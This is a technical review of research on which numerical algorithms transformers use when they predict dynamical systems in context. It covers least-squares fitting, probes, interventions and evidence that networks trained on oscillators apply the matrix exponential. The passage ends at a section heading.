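# Which numerical algorithms transformers use when they learn dynamical systems in context

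## What does a transformer have to do to predict a system it has never seen?

A dynamical system is a rule that turns the present state of something, such as a pendulum, an electrical circuit or a fish population, into its next state. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, can learn to forecast such systems. Since about 2023, several groups have trained them on a harder version of the task, in which the network reads the opening measurements of a system that was not in its training data and predicts what comes next. Its weights stay fixed while it reads, so any improvement in its predictions has to come from the input. Learning from the input in this way is called in-context learning, and which numerical algorithm the network uses to do it is still an open question.

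### States, trajectories and observations

The state of a system is its full description at one moment. For a mass on a spring without friction, the state is two numbers, the position q and the velocity v. Waydo (2003) explains in *Can we get more information about state space formulation?* that someone who knows both at one instant needs no information about the past to predict the motion. A trajectory is the sequence of states recorded at regular intervals Δt.

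If the spring has natural frequency ω (a larger ω means a faster oscillation), physics gives each entry of the trajectory exactly from the one before:

q(t+1) = q(t) cos(ωΔt) + (v(t)/ω) sin(ωΔt)

v(t+1) = v(t) cos(ωΔt) − ω q(t) sin(ωΔt)

Here t counts steps. Both lines multiply the current numbers by constants and add the results, which is what makes the system linear. Stack q and v into a vector x, put the four constants into a matrix W, and the two lines become one:

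x(t+1) = W x(t)

W is the one-step map. One can compute it exactly, using the matrix exponential given by the spring's differential equation, or approximate it with an Euler step, which changes the state at its current rate for a time Δt.

With ω = 1 and Δt equal to a quarter of a period, a mass released from rest at position 1 passes through the states (1, 0), (0, −1), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and then repeats. Now suppose a camera records only the position. It sees 1, 0, −1, 0, 1. The reading 0 comes before −1 the first time and before 1 the second time, so the latest reading no longer settles the next one. What the camera delivers is an observation, a possibly partial and noisy measurement of the state. The general linear form allows for both defects:

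x(t+1) = W x(t) + noise

y(t) = C x(t) + noise

The vector y is the observation, and the matrix C determines which mixture of the state variables the instrument picks up. For the camera, C keeps q and drops v. (The filtering literature usually writes A for the one-step map. Physicists use the same letter for the matrix of rates of change inside the matrix exponential, so W is the safer name.)

### Training on many systems at once

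Engineers have long used system identification to predict the behavior of unknown systems. *In-Context Learning for System Identification* (Rufolo, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two steps: estimate a model from the measured data, then use the model to predict. Someone has to choose a model type, a fitting method and its settings for every new system. The alternative is to train one network, once, on a whole class of systems. *From system models to class models* (Forgione, Pura and Piga, 2023) proposed doing this with an endless stream of simulated systems, each with randomly chosen properties. The network predicts a system's behavior directly, without outputting a model of the system.

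The set-up in von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, is typical. For each training sequence the simulator draws a new W, a random orthogonal matrix (one that rotates or reflects the state without changing its length). In the partly observed version it draws a new C as well. It picks a random starting state and runs the system forward. The network f sees the observations in order and predicts the next one at every step, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

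average over sequences of Σₜ ½ ‖y(t+1) − f(y(1), …, y(t))‖²

A trajectory of 50 observations therefore contains 49 prediction problems, the first with one observation as context and the last with 49. The transformer has to solve all of them with the same weights.

Other groups use different training setups. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained on the spring itself. They used 5,000 series of 65 steps, varied the frequency, time step, starting position and starting velocity, and gave the network both position and velocity. Balim, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?*, trained on 20,000 systems and tested the network on 1,000 new ones. In their linear experiments, the network received five noisy measurements of a state with ten variables.

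A network needs a procedure that uses the context because no single law of motion stored in its weights can fit every system. Two springs of different stiffness can have the same position and velocity but different next states, so no fixed function of the present state can predict both correctly. In the fully observed version of the set-up used by von Oswald and colleagues, W and −W are equally likely, so the best prediction from the present state alone is the zero vector. They conclude that a network cannot reach the lowest possible loss by memorizing one W and one C. Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, make a related point about the simplest linear recurrent networks, which update a running summary with fixed matrices. Those matrices would have to depend on W, which changes with every sequence.

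Balim and colleagues describe what their network learned as "not a specific filter, but a prediction algorithm". They compared it with the Kalman filter, a recursion that gives the best estimate of a hidden state when the linear system is known and the noise is Gaussian. The filter had the true equations and predicted well from the start. The transformer needed about 20 observations to catch up because it first had to work out which system it was observing.

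This argument rules out storing one law, but a transformer trained on a finite set of systems could still store all of their laws. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this with Markov chains, systems that jump at random among a few discrete states (ten in their case) with probabilities that depend on the current state. They trained small transformers on fixed sets of chains. With few chains, the network used the context to recognize which training chain it was seeing and retrieved that chain's stored probabilities, but it failed on new chains. With many, it learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence, which also worked on new chains. With an intermediate number, it first learned to estimate the probabilities and later drifted to recognition, which needs a shorter sequence to predict familiar chains well.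 *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorizing to generalizing in several other tasks, including linear regression, as the variety of training tasks grows.

Forgione and colleagues draw new systems at every training step, so there is no fixed list for the model to memorize. When the list is finite, testing on systems outside it guards against mistaking memorization for a general procedure. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) describes a two-layer network that trains on a single trajectory from one system and must then forecast a different system without retraining. The study treats this as in-context learning too. Training on a new system for every sequence may therefore not be the only way to produce a general procedure, though it has the clearest argument behind it.

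### Inferring the rule, then applying it

Sander and colleagues formally define this task for the case x(t+1) = W x(t). Under their definition, a network learns the process in context if it first estimates W from the sequence and then multiplies a recent state by the estimate. The definition also allows the network to estimate W², which maps a state two steps forward, and apply it to the second-to-last state.

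The spring shows how little data a network can need to infer the rule. The transition from (1, 0) to (0, −1) gives the first column of W, and the transition from (0, −1) to (−1, 0) gives the negative of the second. Three states therefore determine all four entries, and applying W to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), the correct fourth state. A procedure that used the fact that every training system is a frictionless spring would usually need only one transition, because only ω and Δt are unknown and one transition supplies two equations. So more than one algorithm can infer the rule, and which one a network can use depends on how much it has learned about the family of systems.

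By the same reasoning, identifying a five-dimensional system takes six states. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 40,000 noiseless systems with orthogonal 5 × 5 matrices and tested it on held-out ones. Their reference predictor puts the earlier states in one matrix and their successors in another, solves for the matrix W that maps the first to the second, and applies W to the latest state. It makes errors on the first six entries of a sequence and none afterwards.

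Noise spoils the exact solution, because no single matrix then fits every transition. The standard remedy is least squares, which chooses the matrix that makes the sum of squared prediction errors as small as possible:

Ŵ = the W that minimizes Σᵢ ‖x(i+1) − W x(i)‖², summed over the transitions seen so far

The prediction is then Ŵ x(t). For a fully observed linear system with Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction, the least-squares estimate Ŵ is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the matrix under which the observed trajectory is most probable. Least squares is therefore the natural first hypothesis for what a trained network does.

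Partial observation makes both parts harder. The network receives y but not x, so it has no list of states to fit a matrix to, and even with a perfect W it would have no current state to multiply. It could estimate the states if it had W, or W if it had the states, but it starts with neither.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer processes a sequence in parallel, with one position for each observation. At every position it keeps a vector of activations called the hidden state, which is distinct from the state of the spring. A linear map turns each observation into an initial vector, a stack of layers updates it, and another linear map turns the final vector into a prediction. In most of these experiments, each layer consists of attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

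Attention moves information between positions. From each hidden state it computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value, using matrices learned in training. The update at position t is a weighted mix of the values at the positions up to and including t:

h(t) ← h(t) + Σⱼ a(t, j) · value(j), for j ≤ t

The weight a(t, j) depends on the dot product of the query at t with the key at j. In standard attention, a softmax function turns these products into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention omits the softmax and uses the products themselves as weights. Despite its name, its output is not a linear function of the inputs, because the queries, keys and values all depend on the data and are multiplied together. But it uses only sums and products, so theorists can work out exactly what such a layer computes. A layer usually runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel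 and adds their results.

The MLP is a small feedforward network that acts on each position separately. It can transform the information already at a position, for instance by computing a nonlinear function of the observation. To estimate W, however, a network has to compare states with their successors, and only attention can combine information from different positions.

Because its weights are frozen, the network can store what it learns about a new system only in its hidden states. The number of layers limits how many sequential operations it can perform before each prediction, however long the context is. The networks studied are small compared with language models. Balim and colleagues used 12 layers with 8 heads each, and Kantamneni and colleagues used one to five layers with a single head.

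### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The statement "transformers use least squares" can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One can prove that a transformer is able to compute least squares by choosing its weights by hand and checking that the layers then carry out the algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues give weights that reduce the least-squares error step by step, and Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, show how to build a Kalman filter from operations that attention heads can perform. These constructions show that the architecture can carry out the algorithms, but not whether training ever arrives at those weights or anything like them. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) therefore asks separately whether a suitable transformer exists and which algorithm the trained ones encode.

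A second meaning is that a trained network's outputs match those of the algorithm when both run on the same sequences. Akram and Vikalo measure the average squared difference between the two sets of predictions. Balim and colleagues compare the sizes of the errors, which is generally weaker evidence because two predictors can miss by the same amount in different directions. The two sets of predictions can't differ much in this way when the algorithm is the best possible predictor. Either comparison shows a match only for the systems and context lengths tested, and two algorithms that agree on those may differ on others.

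In the strongest sense, a transformer uses an algorithm only if its internals carry that algorithm out. Even perfectly matching outputs cannot establish this, because different computations can give the same prediction. In least squares, for example, one can compute the matrix Ŵ and multiply it by the present state, or form the same prediction as a weighted sum of earlier states without ever computing the matrix. In their work on Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues examined outputs and internals separately. They first compared the network's predictions with those of four ideal predictors. Then they examined where its attention went, and replaced the signals between components with their averages, one connection at a time, to see which connections the predictions depended on. They found that the general method and the recognition method ran on different circuits. However, their analysis of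 a simplified model showed that under some conditions the circuit used for recognition can also carry out the general method, so two transformers could make the same optimal predictions using different circuits.

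## How can one tell which algorithm a trained network is running?

If two transformers can make identical predictions with different circuits, some of the evidence has to come from inside the network. It is easier to see how much each kind of evidence can show on a task much simpler than a dynamical system. In this task, the network reads pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, in which every y is w times its x, and then has to predict y for a new x. The factor w stays the same within a sequence and changes between sequences. Kantamneni and colleagues developed their tests on this task before turning to the oscillator, which involves the same relation because the acceleration of a mass on a frictionless spring is a constant times its position.

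### Two routes to one answer

Suppose the context holds one pair, x₁ = 0.5 and y₁ = 0.2, and the new input is x₂ = 0.25. One way to get y₂ is to divide y₁ by x₁, which gives w = 0.4, and multiply by the new input:

y₂ = (y₁/x₁) x₂ = 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1

Another is to work out how large the new input is relative to the old one and scale y₁ by that ratio:

y₂ = (x₂/x₁) y₁ = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Kantamneni and colleagues use these two routes as their example. Both give the same output for every input, but only the calculation with y₁/x₁ produces w. There, w is an intermediate, a quantity that the algorithm computes on the way to its output. They write an algorithm with an intermediate as Y = g(X, I), where g is the method and I is the intermediate. Here I is w, and g multiplies it by x.

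With more data, least squares offers the same choice between two forms. One multiplies the estimate of w, Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ², by the new input x. The other sums the earlier outputs, giving each yᵢ the weight xᵢx / Σxⱼ². The weighted sum suits attention because a key and a query can produce xᵢx, and yᵢ can be the value. A transformer could therefore plausibly solve the task without computing w.

### Constructions and matching outputs

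A construction with hand-chosen weights also shows how large a network would need to be to run an algorithm. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, studied the same regression task with inputs of d numbers instead of one. They proved that a fixed number of layers can perform one step of gradient descent on one example, using hidden states that grow in proportion to d. For one update of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, their construction needs hidden states that grow with d². In their trained networks, hidden states of size 16 were enough for ridge-like predictions with d = 8, and size 32 was enough with d = 16. That looks like growth with d rather than d², so the networks had probably learned something other than the construction.

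Akram and Vikalo call their measure of the gap between two sets of predictions the mean squared prediction difference:

MSPD(A, B) = average over contexts D and new inputs x of (A(D, x) − B(D, x))²

If the true value is 0 and two predictors output 1 and −1, each has a squared error of 1, but the squared difference between their predictions is 4.

A small MSPD helps identify the algorithm only where the candidates make different predictions. Akyürek and colleagues therefore looked closely at contexts with fewer than d examples, where infinitely many weight vectors fit the data and least squares, by convention, picks the shortest. Their 16-layer network matched least squares there too. They also fitted a weight vector to each predictor's outputs, and these vectors matched as well. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and a single-layer network came closest to one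 step of gradient descent, though the match was not very close.

When the data contained noise, the network's predictions best matched ridge regression with the penalty that minimizes expected error. This is the best possible predictor here, so one would expect any sufficiently capable network to match it.

### Twenty-five small networks

Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers on y = wx, one for each combination of depth (one to five layers) and hidden state size (2, 4, 8, 16 or 32). They used 5,000 sequences of 65 inputs, with w and x between −0.75 and 0.75. The networks also predicted well when the absolute value of w was between 0.75 and 1, outside the training range.

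They first looked for w with probes. A linear probe is a linear function from the hidden state to w, and its R² is the share of the variation in w that it recovers (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average). But a network might store w in another form. It could, for example, keep log w, add log x and take the exponential. To allow for this, Kantamneni and colleagues devised the Taylor probe, which searches for coefficients a₁, …, aₙ such that

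a₁w + a₂w² + … + aₙwⁿ ≈ a linear function of the hidden state

They fitted both sides at once with canonical correlation analysis, a method that finds the most strongly correlated combinations of two sets of variables.

The Taylor probe adds flexibility only on the side of w, and its readout from the network stays linear. This restriction is sensible because, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, unrestricted nonlinear maps can match almost any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, they achieved a perfect match even with language models whose weights were random. Akyürek and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe to read the weight vector well. To check that the probe was not computing the vector itself, they also ran it on networks trained with one constant weight vector, where it did much worse.

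Among the 25 networks, the smaller ones often did not encode w. Larger ones usually encoded it linearly, and three showed signs of a quadratic encoding, meaning the probe did better once it could use w². Adding higher powers of w improved the probe little.

The quality of the encoding also went together with performance. In the best networks, the probe's error and the prediction error fell together as the context grew, and networks that predicted better generally encoded w better. (The data contain no noise, so one pair already determines w. The improvement with more pairs must come from the network's own imprecision in using them.)

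Next they used a reverse probe, which predicts the hidden state from w and w². Its R² is the share of the hidden state's variation that w accounts for. This share was often large, and they reasoned that w would be unlikely to account for so much of the variation if the network did not use it.

The reverse probe also supplies an intervention. Kantamneni and colleagues used it to generate the hidden state that should correspond to w′ = 0.5, put that into the network on every sequence, and divided the output by x to see which w the network now appeared to use. In the worked example, a network that multiplies w by x₂ should change its answer from 0.1 to 0.125. The results were:

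| Result of forcing w′ = 0.5 | Networks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 16 |
| Partly worked, with a linear encoding | 3 |
| Partly worked, with a quadratic encoding | 2 |
| Worked | 4 |

In the quadratic cases, the outputs corresponded to both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected if the network stores w², which is the same for both values.

From these experiments they drew four criteria for saying that a network uses method g with intermediate I:

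1. The network's hidden states encode I. They grade this as correlational evidence.
2. The network performs better when it encodes I better. This is also correlational.
3. I explains almost all the variation in some hidden state. They grade this as weak causal evidence.
4. Changing I in the hidden states changes the output to what g would give with the new value. They grade this as strong causal evidence.

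They expect the first two to hold if the network uses g, but they state that the last two hold if and only if it does, which is a much stronger claim.

### A quantity can be present and unused

Several experiments from 2026 challenge the encoding criterion. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to convert a number N to base B and report the digit at position D. The answer is N/B^D, rounded down, modulo B. With N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, for example, it is 15. The formula suggests B^D and the quotient N/B^D as intermediate steps, and linear probes recovered both at the position where the network reads D, with R² values of 1.00 and 0.96. Some of these quantities were almost as easy to read before training, which suggests that a probe can reach a high R² even if the network hasn't learned to compute the quantity.

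Darade and Thorat then replaced the signals that the output positions read from that position with the corresponding signals from another run. When the other run had a different N or B, no answers changed, although the quotient depends on both. When it had a different D, 99.84% of the answers switched to those of the other run. The output positions were therefore using D from that position, not the quotient. This test covers only one route through the network, but a wider search also found little sign that N, B and D were combined before the output positions.

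In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) found the same gap in networks that predict physical systems. They trained one to predict a pendulum's next state from its current state, and a linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the activations with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the activation's component along the probe's direction with its value from another state. The resulting change in the prediction had a correlation of only −0.01 with the difference in energy between the two states. Predicting the next state doesn't require energy, because position and velocity already determine it. Networks that read a window of past states, including a transformer, gave similar results.

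When Liao and Cao trained a new output layer on the same activations to predict a quantity that depends on energy, the correlation rose to 0.97. They conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the high correlation makes it seem, because they trained the new layer to extract energy. But it does confirm that the probe's direction contained usable information that the original prediction left unused.

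They also report twelve networks that all encoded the relevant quantity with an R² of 1.00, yet six failed on unfamiliar data and six did well, so encoding quality could not predict which would fail. Where encoding and performance do rise together, as among the 25 small transformers, network size could be driving both. The comparison within one network as its context grows is better because it holds size fixed, but more context could improve many quantities at once.

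Failing to decode a quantity also does not prove that the network doesn't use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision transformers that count objects, swapping some hidden states changed the count even though probes could recover little about the count from those states.

The variance criterion has a different weakness. A reverse probe is still a regression on recorded activations and changes nothing in the network, so "weak causal" overstates the evidence it provides. A network can also use w without devoting most of a hidden state to it, since it also needs x and may keep both in the same place. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) gives an extreme example from the language model Llama-2-7B. Among its probes for people's birth years, the one that best steered the model's answers pointed along a direction with a variance of 3.83, while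 the largest variance in any direction was 25,570. A large share of variance is more suggestive in a tiny network whose task has only one unknown, but the criterion's "only if" does not hold in general.

### When interventions mislead

Forcing a new value of w is the best of the four tests, because it makes a numerical prediction that should fail if w is only a by-product of the computation. A negative result is hard to interpret, and 16 of the 25 networks gave one. Those networks may have used the method that does not involve w, and the smaller ones often showed no encoding of w, but an intervention can also fail for other reasons.

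One is a badly aimed probe. Emneby and colleagues worked out how much weight a linear probe puts on each principal direction of the activations (the uncorrelated directions along which they vary):

weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction that hardly varies gets a large weight even if its covariance with the target is tiny. An unpenalized probe can therefore decode the target very well but point in directions that the network does not use. In a small transformer trained on a system with three hidden states, the unpenalized probe decoded the target about 40 times more accurately than a penalized one, but steering with it had almost no effect. Steering with the penalized probe gave an error about 100 times smaller than steering with the unpenalized one.

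A reverse probe largely avoids this problem. For a single quantity, it follows the covariance between the quantity and the hidden state, which is also the direction the penalized probe approaches as λ grows. However, entirely replacing the original hidden state with one generated from w alone deletes whatever else the network was storing there.

The result also depends on where one intervenes. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) describes a language model in which a conversation partner's expertise was easiest to decode at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect. Effects began only near layer 36. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) removed the encoded nesting depth from transformers trained on nested brackets with almost no loss of accuracy. Preventing a closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket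 lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points. Further tests on queries and keys suggested that the encoded directions did help steer this attention. A quantity can therefore seem unused because the intervention comes after the step that uses it. A network may also hold several copies of a quantity, as Liao and Cao found, so overwriting one leaves the others in place.

Positive results also need checking, because an intervention can produce the expected output by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal operation (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied methods that search for the most effective direction to change. In one small language model, copying a single learned direction from another run moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input. To first order, the effects of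 the parts of a hidden state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have an opposing effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend copying the whole hidden state as a reference.

This kind of inflation is less of a worry for the test with w′ = 0.5, because Kantamneni and colleagues fitted the reverse probe to hidden states rather than outputs. Success also meant hitting a particular value, so a larger effect did not count as a better result. Testing a range of target values would make the test stricter.

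*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports such a test for in-context learning. Its transformers represent the context as a mixture of known tasks. Replacing the encoded mixture with a random one moved the outputs most of the way to what the new mixture predicts. In one experiment, the KL divergence between the outputs and that prediction fell from 0.23 to 0.06, where zero means the two distributions are identical. Interventions in the same subspace with the tasks wrongly assigned left a divergence of 0.14 to 0.20, so the effect depended on the specific values and not just on changing something in the subspace.

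### Algorithms with the same or related intermediates

Even a perfect intervention on w shows only that the network multiplies an estimate of w by x, not how it computed the estimate. The network could use the latest ratio y/x, average all the ratios or apply least squares, which all give exactly the same w on noiseless data.

Using the latest ratio, averaging the ratios and fitting by least squares give different estimates when the data are inconsistent. For example, the pairs (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.08) have ratios 0.4 and 0.8. The latest ratio is 0.8, the average is 0.6, and least squares gives (0.1 + 0.008)/(0.25 + 0.01), or about 0.42, because it gives more weight to the pair with the larger x. The networks in the testbed saw only noiseless sequences, so the four successful interventions cannot distinguish these methods. This is a serious gap for dynamical systems, because estimating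 the one-step map is half the task.

Two algorithms can also have intermediates that are functions of each other. Suppose a network encodes only w, with w spread evenly between −0.75 and 0.75. A linear probe for w³ would reach an R² of 0.84, because w³ increases with w. Someone testing an algorithm based on w³ might take that as support. The same problem arises with the oscillator, where the matrix exponential is a function of the matrix that an Euler step uses.

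To check whether a probe score could be a by-product of another intermediate, Kantamneni and colleagues generate artificial hidden states from the favored intermediate alone and probe them for its rivals. If the rivals score about as well there as in the real network, their scores could be by-products. The favored intermediate is then sufficient to explain the probe results, but the network could still be computing both.

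### Reading weights and removing connections

A more direct approach is to read the algorithm from the weights. This works best in linear attention, where one can write out a layer's computation and compare it with a construction. The comparison must account for different weights that compute the same thing. For instance, doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves every attention weight unchanged, so only the product of the two matrices matters. With softmax attention and MLPs, the formulas soon become hard to interpret. Kantamneni and colleagues chose to use probes instead, and point out that researchers studying how transformers do modular addition reached competing accounts of the algorithm.

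Pruning means removing connections from a network to test whether it still works without them. This can show which positions and layers need to communicate, and rule out algorithms that need a connection the network can do without. Darade and Thorat kept about a fifth of the attention connections in their base-conversion networks, and accuracy fell from 99.83% to 93.40%. The remaining connections carried N, B and D to the output positions mostly separately, which fits their finding that the output does not read the quotient from an earlier position. They describe these connections as sufficient for most of the performance, but do not claim that they are the only such set.

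That caution is justified. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 different subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly, each with hundreds of consistent interpretations on average. They also tested two different algorithms by intervention, and both got perfect scores. This contradicts the "if and only if" in the intervention criterion, at least for small networks with binary variables. A task with continuous values allows more demanding tests, because each algorithm has to predict exact numbers over a range of changes. The number of valid explanations also fell when Méloux and colleagues trained networks on more logical functions at once, up to four, but did not fall significantly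 beyond that.

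## Does a transformer trained on oscillators take Euler steps or apply the exact solution?

Kantamneni and colleagues developed their four tests to answer this question. The mass on a spring suits the purpose because there are several standard numerical methods for computing its motion over time, and each computes a different intermediate matrix. Researchers can look for these matrices inside a network.

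### The oscillator as a matrix equation

With friction included, the position q of the mass obeys

q″ + 2γq′ + ω²q = 0

Here q′ is the velocity, q″ is the acceleration, ω is the natural frequency and γ is the strength of the damping. The usual way to simplify an equation with a second derivative is to treat the velocity v as a variable of its own. This gives q′ = v and v′ = −ω²q − 2γv, which fit into one equation for the state x = (q, v):

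x′ = Ax, with A = [[0, 1], [−ω², −2γ]]

The inner brackets are the rows of the matrix. Multiplying the state by A gives the state's rate of change at that instant.

The network sees neither A nor Δt. It sees states recorded at intervals of Δt, and the exact relation between one state and the next is

x(t+1) = exp(AΔt) x(t), where exp(M) = I + M + M²/2! + M³/3! + …

and I is the identity matrix. Without friction, A² equals −ω²I, so the series adds up to cosines and sines:

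exp(AΔt) = [[cos ωΔt, (sin ωΔt)/ω], [−ω sin ωΔt, cos ωΔt]]

These are the four constants in the one-step map W of the frictionless spring.

### Three ways to take a step

Kantamneni and colleagues thought a transformer was unlikely to use the textbook formula for position as a function of time, so they proposed three numerical methods it might use instead.

A linear multistep method combines several recent states with the rates of change at those states:

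x(t+1) = Σⱼ αⱼ x(t−j) + Σⱼ βⱼ AΔt x(t−j)

The α's and β's are constants that do not depend on the system. Setting α₀ = β₀ = 1 and the rest to zero gives the Euler step, x(t+1) = x(t) + AΔt x(t). The intermediate is AΔt.

A Taylor expansion uses only the latest state but adds higher powers of the same matrix, up to some order k:

x(t+1) = [I + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2! + … + (AΔt)ᵏ/k!] x(t)

The order-k Taylor expansion method uses the powers (AΔt)ʲ as intermediates. It is the Euler step when k = 1 and approaches the matrix exponential method, whose intermediate is exp(AΔt), as k goes to infinity.

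Take a frictionless spring with ω = 1 and Δt = 1 that starts at rest at position 1. The amplitude √(q² + v²) of this spring should stay at 1 forever. If each method runs on its own predictions, the results are:

| Method | State after one step | Amplitude after one step | Amplitude after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 32 |
| Third-order Taylor | (0.5, −0.833) | 0.97 | 0.75 |
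| Matrix exponential | (0.540, −0.841) | 1 | 1 |

A transformer that predicts one step ahead receives the true states each time, so its errors do not build up. But even a single approximate step is very inaccurate if Δt is long. If Δt is one full period, a mass that starts at (1, 0) returns to (1, 0), but a third-order Taylor step gives (−18.7, 35.1).

### What the probes and interventions found

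The training data contained many long time steps. Kantamneni and colleagues drew ω between π/4 and 5π/4, the starting position and velocity between −1 and 1, and the time step Δt between zero and a full period. A single Euler step is off by more than 12% of the amplitude whenever ωΔt exceeds 0.5, as it does in about 92% of such series. They trained 25 networks on noiseless series of 65 steps, using the same network sizes as in their regression experiments. The networks had no layer normalization (a rescaling of activations that most transformers use) and read the positions and velocities as raw numbers. They predicted the motion of springs with frequencies outside the training range, and their predictions improved as the context grew.

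The predictions are too accurate to come from plain Euler steps. One network with four layers and hidden states of size 8 had a mean squared error of 0.00035. Euler steps would give an error of about 5.7 for springs with ω = 1 and the same range of step sizes relative to the period.

To find out what the networks did instead, Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the three intermediates with linear probes. They used the third power of AΔt to represent the Taylor method, and other powers up to the fifth gave similar results. The scores were:

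| Test | Multistep | Taylor | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding (R², best network) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Variance of the hidden state explained (best network) | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after the intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The exponential does best in every row, but two of the rows report only the best of the 25 networks, so they don't describe a typical one. An encoding score also can't show that a network uses the matrix. For both the pendulum and an electrical circuit, which obeys the same kind of equation as the spring, Liao and Cao found that the energy could be read from the network but that the network didn't use it.

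The main evidence therefore comes from the interventions. For each candidate, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced the network's hidden state with one that a reverse probe generated from the correct intermediate. If that matrix held the necessary information, the network should still have predicted the spring's motion. With exp(AΔt), 18 of the 25 networks did better than a baseline that always guesses the dataset's average. With AΔt or its third power, 11 did. Guessing the average is easy to beat, so the difference in accuracy is stronger evidence. Interventions with the exponential were the most accurate by an order of magnitude.

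They then replaced Δt with a false value, recalculated the intermediates and generated new hidden states from them to test whether the network would behave as if the series had the false Δt. The exponential gave the best results in both networks they tested, even though they chose one because AΔt and (AΔt)³ explained its hidden states unusually well. Changing ω instead led to the same conclusion.

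The high scores for the other two methods, multistep and Taylor, could be by-products of the exponential, which is a sum of powers of AΔt. In synthetic hidden states generated from exp(AΔt) alone, the intermediates of both methods had encoding and variance scores close to those in the real networks.

A short calculation, with ω fixed at 1 and Δt spread evenly over a full period, supports this. A linear probe given only exp(AΔt) would recover AΔt with an R² of 0.61 and its third power with 0.60, not far below the observed 0.66 and 0.67. A linear probe given only AΔt would recover exp(AΔt) with an average R² of about 0.30, because AΔt is uncorrelated with the cosine over a full period. So a linear encoding of exp(AΔt) could explain the weaker signals, but a linear encoding of AΔt could not explain the observed 0.84 for exp(AΔt).

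Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the transformer likely uses the matrix exponential. They suspect that it uses only this method but say that their experiments do not rule out others running alongside it. In the journal version of the study, *How Do Transformers Model Physics?* (2024), Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark add that the exponential makes no assumption about step size, which makes it the more general method for data like these.

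### Springs with friction

The evidence is much weaker for springs with friction. An underdamped spring (γ < ω) oscillates as it comes to rest, while an overdamped spring (γ > ω) returns to rest without oscillating. Kantamneni and colleagues trained on 5,000 series of 32 steps and limited Δt to one thirteenth of a natural period so that the motion would not die out too soon.

On underdamped springs, the encoding scores were 0.51 for the multistep method, 0.25 for the Taylor expansion and 0.54 for the exponential. In the same order, the correlations with performance were 0.44, 0.39 and 0.44. The methods' intermediates explained only 15%, 11% and 16% of the variance in the hidden states, and less than a quarter combined. Kantamneni and colleagues give no intervention results for this case, and they advise caution in generalizing the finding from frictionless springs.

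They offer three possible explanations. The network may use a method not on their list, perhaps an approximate one, since approximations work better when the steps are short. It may need less precision, because a damped spring settles toward zero. In line with this, the encodings faded as the context grew, which did not happen without friction. Or the matrices may be harder to encode because more of their entries vary. This last explanation seems to account for little by itself, because friction raises the number of distinct varying entries in exp(AΔt) only from three to four, while the variance the matrix explains falls from 0.78 to 0.16.

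The short steps also make the methods harder to tell apart. When Δt is small, exp(AΔt) is nearly I + AΔt, so a network that encodes either matrix will seem to encode the other. For a frictionless spring with ω = 1 and steps this short, a linear function of AΔt recovers every entry of exp(AΔt) with an R² of about 0.94 or more. Either method would therefore be expected to produce close scores, such as 0.51 and 0.54. This similarity does not explain why both scores are low, and the large unexplained share of the hidden states is the best reason to take seriously the possibility of an unlisted method. The experiment also changed the friction, the range of steps and the length of the series together. Training on frictionless springs with the same short steps would show how much of the drop is due to friction.

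In the damped experiments, networks trained only on underdamped springs could predict overdamped ones from context. The textbook formula for an underdamped spring contains sines and cosines, while the overdamped formula contains only exponentials, so a network that had learned the underdamped formula should have failed. Kantamneni and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses a numerical method that works for both cases. One such method would be to estimate a 2 × 2 map from the observed transitions, which would not require a value for the friction.

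### A fitted map would pass the same tests

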